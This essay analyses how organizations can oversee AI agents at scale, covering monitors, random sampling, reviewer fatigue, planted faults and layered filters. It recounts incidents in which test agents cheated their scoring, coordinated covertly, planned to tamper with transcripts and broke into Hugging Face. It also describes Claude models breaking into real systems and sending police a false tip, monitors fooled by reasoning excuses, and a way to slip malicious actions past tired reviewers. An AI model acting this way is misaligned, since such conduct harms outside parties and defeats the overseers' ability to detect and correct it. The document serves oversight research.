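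OpenAI also reported that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, plus some they didn't report. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that this tells outsiders little if employees notice only obvious misconduct. A better test is to write transcripts of made-up attacks and count how many the monitor flags, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do. That gives a figure for *d*, though it applies to real attacks only if the made-up ones resemble them. The paper also recommends that companies publish how many of these transcripts reach a human reviewer, since a later filter can discard one that the monitor flagged.

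A count of zero also covers only the runs that somebody monitored. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, but 0.1 percent of tens of millions of runs is still tens of thousands. Other kinds of work can fall outside the monitoring system. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's public account, monitors of the agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them on those tests.

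Drug trials that find no side effects raise a similar problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that blatant scheming was very rare among the many runs it monitored, but much weaker evidence that skilled scheming was rare, because the monitor may have missed it.

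### Random samples and the rule of three

An organization can also check its agents without a monitor. It knows every run it has started, so it can have people read a random sample. An intelligence service can sample only the messages it has intercepted, not everything its adversary has said, written or planned. Japan's diplomatic messages did not contain the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so no random sample of them would have revealed it.

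Random sampling has the greatest advantage when measuring how common something is. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds 20 bad ones can estimate that about 2 percent of all transcripts are bad, give or take about one percentage point. Flagged transcripts and user complaints cannot give that figure by themselves, however many there are, because they are not a random sample.

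If the sample turns up nothing bad, a simple formula gives an upper limit on the base rate. When a share *p* of all runs is bad, the chance that one randomly chosen run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the largest base rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

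Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if *n* random samples contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a particular operation. A surgeon with 300 successful operations can conclude that the risk is probably below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

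Suppose an organization has 10 million runs, and reviewers read a sample of 3,000 and find no misconduct. At ten minutes per run, this takes 500 hours and puts the rate of bad runs below one in 1,000. That is useful for ordinary misconduct, but there could still be as many as 10,000 bad runs. If there are only 10, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3 percent chance of including even one. To put the rate below one in a million, reviewers would have to read about 3 million runs and find no misconduct in any of them. That would take half a million hours, several times as long as reading everything flagged by a monitor with a 5 percent false-positive rate.

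The rule also limits what anyone can know about a monitor. METR's reviewers confirmed 1,014 harmless transcripts. If a monitor had flagged none of them, METR could have concluded only that the monitor's false-positive rate was below about 0.3 percent, which could still mean 30,000 false alarms in 10 million. To show that the rate was below one in a million, METR would have needed about 3 million confirmed harmless transcripts. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds that the required number of examples grows even faster for a related problem, checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the margin of error has to shrink along with the error rate, auditors need roughly a hundred times as many examples when errors become ten times rarer.

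The rule of three assumes that a reviewer who reads a bad transcript will recognize it. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad transcripts, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also assumes that the transcript still contains the evidence. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, which predicts that more frequent random audits would deter some violations but encourage agents to conceal the rest more thoroughly. This is a theoretical prediction, not a finding about real agents, but it is a reason to keep the records where agents cannot alter them.

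An organization can learn more from a sample by drawing it from a smaller group of runs. Suppose that only 10,000 of the 10 million runs had access to the passwords needed to do serious damage. Then 3,000 clean samples from that group would put an upper limit of about 10 on the number of bad runs in it, for the same 500 hours of reading. The organization can do this because it hands out the passwords and knows which runs received them. The result would not cover an agent that got a password another way, because its run would not be in the group.

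## What happens when people have too little time to review?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged transcript and read the last one of the day as carefully as the first. Neither assumption holds for long when flags arrive faster than people can clear them. A queue builds up, reviewers spend less time on each transcript, and eventually they approve them out of habit.

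### From a queue to a habit

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag can clear 48 in an eight-hour day. If 60 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 12 a day and reaches 600 after 50 working days. A new flag then waits more than twelve working days for review, by which time an agent that was copying customer records has probably finished. The reviewer could keep up by spending eight minutes on each flag instead of ten, which might do little harm. But if the organization later runs four times as many agents and receives 240 flags a day, the reviewer will have only two minutes for each.

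Hurried reading is harder to notice than a growing queue, because a reviewer who skims everything seems to be keeping up, and skimming rarely leads to a mistake. If one flag in 1,100 is critical, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unopened would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the last stage "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the overall decline "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. They warn that it can set in long before any failure gets through.

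Computer security teams already work under this kind of pressure. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 percent of staff in security operations centers experience burnout. The burnout figure does not measure how many real intrusions analysts miss as a result.

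### How developers and scientists oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never chose to read its reasoning, and those who did look at the logs only glanced at them. Their reason was sensible, since they often split the work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly, and planned to check the result.

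Checking the result was hard too. The agents produced a great deal of code, and the developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. An agent that fixed one mistake might also alter something else, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix. Many took shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even when an agent had written the tests.

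The 17 developers interviewed differed in how closely they checked agents' work. One read and approved every line in serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Some experienced developers settled for partial checks even though they knew agents make mistakes. The interviews cannot show how common each habit is now, because they took place in July and August 2025 and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

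Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research tasks. The scientists run the agents on set tasks and examine the results and logs afterward, rather than watching continuously. On closer review, they found that some tasks that had looked complete relied on a shortcut or on misaligned data.

Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax. If so, a more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. The fieldwork does not show which effect is larger.

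### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a rested reviewer with enough time may miss a critical transcript simply because such transcripts are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2005 by asking people to search images for a target. People missed the target 7 percent of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30 percent of the time when it appeared in 1 percent of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

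Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20 percent of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40 percent when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

Professionals who know that lives are at stake show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 breast scans into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the scans were added so slowly that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

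*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was about 1.8 standard deviations, though the true average may be lower because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

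People also search less when they expect to find nothing. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner. Wolfe doubts that willpower helps much, because people have little voluntary control over how they search.

All these experiments used images that people can search quickly, so their miss rates cannot simply be applied to transcripts. But the cause of the misses, a low expectation of finding anything, is very likely present in a reviewer who has just read several hundred false alarms. Even among flagged transcripts, critical ones would be far rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which usually appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images. If a monitor flagged nine out of ten critical transcripts and reviewers missed 30 percent of those, they would find about six.

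Each specific kind of problem is rarer still. Players of a smartphone game about airport screening spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees agents exceed their permissions might still overlook the first agent that tampers with its own logs.

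### Can more review make an organization less safe?

An anxious principal may respond to missed warnings by sending people more to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what could happen if each extra item wears the reviewer down. An automatic guard gives every action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 percent. After *n* reviews, that chance is:

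*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Turan simulated a reviewer checking 125 hand-labeled actions. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and only a fifth from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
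|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. The formula also leaves out rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

The safest shares in the table are a poor guide for a real organization because Turan chose difficult cases. A person should have approved or blocked 83 of the 125 actions, so it is unsurprising that the best policy sends about two-thirds of the set to a reviewer. Where nearly every action is harmless, the best share would presumably be far smaller. It is still plausible, as a more general point, that a request to approve something trivial uses attention the reviewer may later need for a dangerous one.

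An attacker could exploit this. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, the malicious one got through 40 percent of the time after only 50 routine actions. When the guard sent 26 percent, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 routine actions.

Rest may cure fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who supervise automation will gradually lose skill. Supervisors get less practice at the underlying work, so they may be least able to step in when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on signals such as user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that write confident summaries and hide awkward details.

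One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from self-reports, and they describe the training loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

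### Planting known faults

Airports partly remedy the rarity of threats by projecting stored pictures of guns, bombs and other dangerous items onto X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and the airport can measure how well they are doing, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. An organization can do the same by mixing transcripts of known misconduct in with the real flags. It could write the transcripts by hand or produce them by setting an agent to misbehave in a sealed test environment.

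Laboratory evidence suggests that planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. One ordinary display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

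The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and if every planted target was one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested a reason. Planting one letter more often led people to look first at shapes resembling that letter, but not to inspect more of the display. A company that planted only stolen passwords might therefore teach its reviewers to find only stolen passwords. It would need to plant many kinds of misconduct, and it still could not plant a kind that nobody had thought of.

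Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of improving detection, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. An organization that can afford only one of these methods might do better with a second reader, at least for its most serious flags.

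The kind of feedback may also matter. Caruso and colleagues found that people who were told after every image whether they were right were more biased toward answering "nothing there", probably because nearly every message confirmed that answer. It may be better to tell reviewers which planted faults they missed than to congratulate them on each false alarm they dismissed.

Planting faults for reviewers to find adds little reading time. Suppose that reviewers face 10,000 flags, nine of them critical, and the organization adds 100 planted faults. The share of flags that contain something bad rises from about one in 1,100 to about one in 93, and the extra reading takes 17 hours on top of nearly 1,700.

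The planted faults also let the organization estimate what share of faults reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from ordinary review. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, their detection rate for faults of that kind is about 70 percent, give or take 13 points. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what people catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. If the rate falls from 90 percent on quiet days to 60 percent on busy ones, the organization has learned roughly how much work its reviewers can handle. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance, which might lead reviewers to concentrate on spotting the tests.

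An intelligence service could also plant false reports among its real ones, so this remedy does not depend entirely on owning the agents. But owning them makes realistic tests easier, because the organization can produce a test transcript with the same models, tools and log format as the real ones.

### Slowing the agents

An organization can make its own AI agents wait until people have reviewed their work, because the agents create the review queue. Israeli analysts did not have that option with the Egyptian army in October 1973, when they had intelligence reports still to read.

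Reid and colleagues propose that each organization set a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The organization would track how long items have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule an agent, and how many planted faults they catch. When the load passes the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The framework leaves each organization to decide what load is sustainable, which it can test using the planted faults.

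Such a limit would also weaken the attack in Turan's second simulation, because a flood of requests would halt agents instead of exhausting the reviewer. The attacker might then use the flood to bring the organization to a standstill, but that is usually less dangerous than a reviewer approving a malicious action.

One objection is that organizations deploy agents because they are fast. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their value if people must review every action. An agent that needs approval at six in the evening may wait until the next morning, while a competitor's agents work through the night. Managers with deadlines will want to raise the limit, and reviewers who know that forty agents are waiting may approve requests just to get work moving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers neither benefit from what they approve nor have targets that reward speed.

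Most actions need not wait for a person to review them. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that can be undone, and have people review those that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain. Srikumar and Nguyen likewise argue that an agent that summarizes meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications for compliance. The developers who let agents work freely on prototypes but read every line of production code were already doing this informally.

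Tiering can save a lot of time. The reviewer with 60 flags a day has time to read only 48. Suppose 40 of the 60 concern actions that the organization can easily reverse. If the reviewer reads the other 20 and a random tenth of the 40, that makes 24 transcripts a day, with twenty minutes for each. Only the agents behind the 20 serious flags have to wait for review. However, 36 flags go unread, and some of them may be early signs of something worse.

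It also depends on sorting actions correctly, which is difficult. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent was following a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again after being restored. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems. In one run, an agent that needed to ask a colleague a question changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account name back.

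Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. A reviewer who sees only the final, irreversible step may approve a payment that looks correct but is based on a mistake made hours earlier. Most of these runs came from tests in which agents answered research questions, so the proportions may differ in a company. Still, an organization should sort actions by whether it can undo their effects and whether anyone would notice in time to do so. Editing a file with hourly backups can go in the lower tier, but emailing a customer or reading a password cannot, even though reading a password changes nothing.

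## Can AI be trusted to choose which records people see?

When there are millions of transcripts, software does most of the choosing about which ones a reviewer sees. In 1971 Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, argued that a computer or a new office saves the rest of an organization attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it produces.

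A monitor can read an enormous amount and still fail to meet Simon's condition. In the earlier example, a monitor turned 10 million transcripts into about 10,000 alarms. If nobody had been reading those transcripts, the monitor saves no reading time and gives reviewers almost 1,700 hours of new reading. The organization may well be safer, but overseeing it takes more human attention. One way to reduce the reviewers' load is to put another AI filter between them and the monitor, as Anthropic does.

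### Two filters in a row

Suppose a second AI model examines the flagged transcripts and keeps 90 percent of the critical ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the first monitor's, so a transcript that fooled the first is no more likely than any other to fool the second. About 100 false alarms and eight of the nine critical transcripts would then remain. Reviewers could read them all in 18 hours, and one transcript in 13 would be critical instead of one in 1,100.

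Independence is a lot to ask. The harmless transcripts that reach the second filter are not typical, because each contains something that looked bad to the first monitor. An agent may have deleted a thousand files, for example, because its user wanted them gone. A second model that learned from similar text may misread the same transcript for the same reason. Call *s* the share of the first monitor's mistakes that the second filter is bound to repeat. The number of false alarms left is then:

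10,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01)

| Share of mistakes the second filter repeats | False alarms left | Chance that a remaining transcript is critical | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 in 13 | 18 |
| 10% | 1,090 | 1 in 134 | 183 |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1 in 590 | 843 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,670 |

The table applies the same overlap to the critical transcripts, and eight or nine of them survive in every row. An overlap of only a tenth makes the reviewers' job ten times as long. Improving the second filter without reducing the overlap would hardly help, because 1,000 false alarms would remain even if it judged all the other transcripts perfectly.

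An organization can also use a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the second has the same error rates and reads all 10 million transcripts, and reviewers receive anything either monitor flags. If the errors are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both will miss a given critical transcript, but reviewers will also get about 10,000 more false alarms. In the worst case, the two monitors miss the same critical transcripts but raise different false alarms, so reviewers have twice as much to read and find nothing new.

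An organization can plant faults to measure how often two monitors miss the same ones. If each monitor misses 100 out of 1,000 planted faults, and their misses are independent, about 10 faults should get past both. If 60 get past both, the second monitor is a much weaker safeguard than its own score suggests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks caused much of what followed.

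OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. On July 8, one found a way to leave messages in a shared service for installing software, and others replied. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, assigned each other tasks and sometimes argued over shared equipment.

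Most of the agents had already obtained their hidden strings by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. Their search for clues led them to Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company, breaking into its systems and copying some private data between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's version of the test never included that transcript check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents declined to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

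OpenAI took more than a week to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led staff to the agents, and a day later they connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in.

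OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that it had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses on released models to measure the agents' full hacking ability. In an August post, it confirmed that no chain-of-thought monitors were running either. Nobody seems to have switched them off during these runs. According to the technical report, OpenAI had concentrated that monitoring on internal coding and had done less of it on research work.

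OpenAI's claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning refers to the monitors it had in use by late August. By then, OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior. The version available in early July might have done worse.

An alarm might not have been enough, because staff had already seen several signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they rebuilt it, which happened to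 erase the message board. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of the response did not yet know about the board or what it meant.

This resembles the FBI's Phoenix memo of 2001 more than a backlog of unread files. People had seen the evidence, but it did not reach those who could have put it together. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule reverses that default, but it depends on severe alarms being rare. With 50 false ones a day, staff would be pausing something about every half hour.

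### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at the company over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person would need about 195,000 hours to read them all, or nearly a century of full-time work. If the three investigators worked eight-hour days, they had 144 hours between them, which is not quite enough to read one transcript of that length, so they could not have read even a small random sample of complete transcripts.

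So the investigators used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, running as agents that often managed large teams of other agents. At OpenAI's limit of 400 million tokens a minute, the model could process all the transcripts in about ten minutes. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 per transcript. The analysis agents searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to inspect.

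GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for the analysis because about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had since restricted. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. Another company's model might have had different blind spots, but OpenAI would presumably have had to let it read confidential records.

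The analysis agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts in which agents had faked some of their recorded actions found 96 but missed several, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. Results could also depend heavily on how a question was framed. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found around 50 percent.

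METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not plainly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

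That is a shared error of the kind in the table, and here the second opinion made matters worse. It is only one case, and the investigators caught it. But two copies of a model may agree about a transcript because the same bad excuse misled both.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. By volume alone, they easily met Simon's condition, since a thousand pages of 500 words take about 33 hours to read, while the transcripts would take a century. But the investigators found many of the pages hard to understand, and the most important findings were often buried in them. To check a claim, they had to go back to a passage in a transcript or on the message board and read much of the surrounding text to make sense of it. A summary that readers have to verify saves less attention than its length suggests, and relying on it without checking can be dangerous.

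METR defends the method by saying that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The arithmetic supports this. On their own, the investigators could have searched for keywords and read scattered excerpts, much as the analysts did with the 2,000 documents on the Ariane rocket. They would probably have missed how the attack grew out of a larger effort to fool the scoring program, because they worked this out by tracing tens of thousands of messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

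But the defense compares AI analysis with almost no analysis, which does not establish that the findings are right. METR also thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, and that better instructions helped only somewhat. It said it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

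Some of its findings deserve more trust than others. The investigators checked how much of the activity their transcripts covered by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They also had to reconstruct when each action took place, and they tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. A small group could repeat either check in a reasonable time.

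Statements about why the agents acted as they did, or how impressive their cooperation was, are harder to test because they depend on which anecdotes the analysis agents chose and how they told them. METR warned that its own impressions might be too charitable to the attackers for this reason. An organization that uses AI to read its records could likewise rely on AI for counts that people can spot-check, but have people read the original passages before accepting a judgment about motive.

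The investigators also depended on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They took the recurring word "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. The investigators learned only then that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually one that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

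### Anthropic's search for break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on July 23 and found three break-ins the next day. In each case, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet, and it got into a real organization's systems. The programmer Willison noted in *30th July 2026* (2026) that the earliest case dated from April. Its transcript had been in Anthropic's files for about three months before anyone looked for it.

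The review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, before an outside inspection by METR had begun, while they were gathering transcripts for it. Among the missed transcripts they found a fourth break-in, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

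Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking tests. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those, which would have taken people about 1.5 million hours at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious or worse.

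The four known incidents tested the search, and it found all of them, which is some evidence that it works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, so the detection rate is probably better than half, but four cases cannot show much more than that. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it set up the search. And the first stage could have filtered out a harmful act that left no sign of internet access, such as sabotage of Anthropic's own code.

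A search can cover the right transcripts and still misjudge their contents. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught them reliably, but some new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run would have missed the worst one. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning included repeated claims that none of this was real, and the monitor treated them as true and found no real harm.

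So the problem METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol also occurs in another company's monitors, and it can affect people too. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures because Claude appeared to think it was in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September. Anthropic now thought Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and said the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

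One way to make two filters less alike is to show them different parts of the transcript. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without anything that came before, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognize a real system. So one filter could read the whole transcript while another read only the actions and their results. The second would lose valuable evidence, since OpenAI's agents often stated openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a company without permission. But an excuse in the chain of thought could not mislead it. Anthropic's results with two classifiers give this idea a little support. One that looks for dangerous hacking would have blocked all three of the incidents first reported, and one that reviews the actions of coding agents would have blocked two. Different filters evidently make some different mistakes,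 although three incidents are too few to estimate how often.

### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

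Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a report on a small news site, says that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. That was 72 days after the model sent it. The date fits the police department's complaint, also reported by Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic took an "unacceptable" two months to detect and report the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police heard about the tip from Anthropic on October 7 and then found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

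The spam filter kept a worthless tip away from busy detectives. To Anthropic, the same message was a signal that one of its models was giving false information to the police. Whether a record is signal or noise depends on who needs it and why, so a filter cannot sort records well until someone decides what it should look for.

That decision may explain why the tip took so long to find. Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on September 9, almost three weeks before the reported discovery. Even if that search included the July 18 run, Anthropic was looking for break-ins. It considers the false tip and the other cases in its October post significantly less severe than the break-ins, so it could have searched for anything as serious as a break-in, correctly reported finding nothing more, and still missed the tip.

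Another possible explanation is that a filter judged the run poorly. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that compared the run with those instructions might have found no violation, since filling in web forms is ordinary for such an agent. To identify the problem, the monitor would have had to detect that the form went to the police, that the murder was real and that the model could not have witnessed anything. The published facts do not show which explanation is right.

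### Volume, aim and judgment

The delays in these cases were long, and their causes differed.

| What happened | Time until the company knew | What seems to have caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 9 days | No monitor on these runs, and staff did not follow up earlier signs |
| Earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic first reported | About 3 months | No search for break-ins until OpenAI disclosed its own |
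| A fourth Claude break-in | About 7 months | An AI agent's search left out a set of transcripts |
| The false police tip | 72 days | Unclear |

Volume alone does not explain any of them. It did contribute to the fourth break-in going unnoticed, because the number of transcripts was one of Anthropic's reasons for using a quick search that turned out to be incomplete. But once Anthropic searched the right transcripts, it found incidents quickly, even among hundreds of millions.

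The most common fault was that the organization's filters did not cover the right records. A company should find this easier to correct than an intelligence service would, because it knows every run it has started and can compare those runs with the ones its monitors have covered. This check doesn't require anyone to read the records or exercise judgment. With it, OpenAI would have found that its hacking tests had no chain-of-thought monitor, and Anthropic might have found in July that its search had skipped a set of transcripts.

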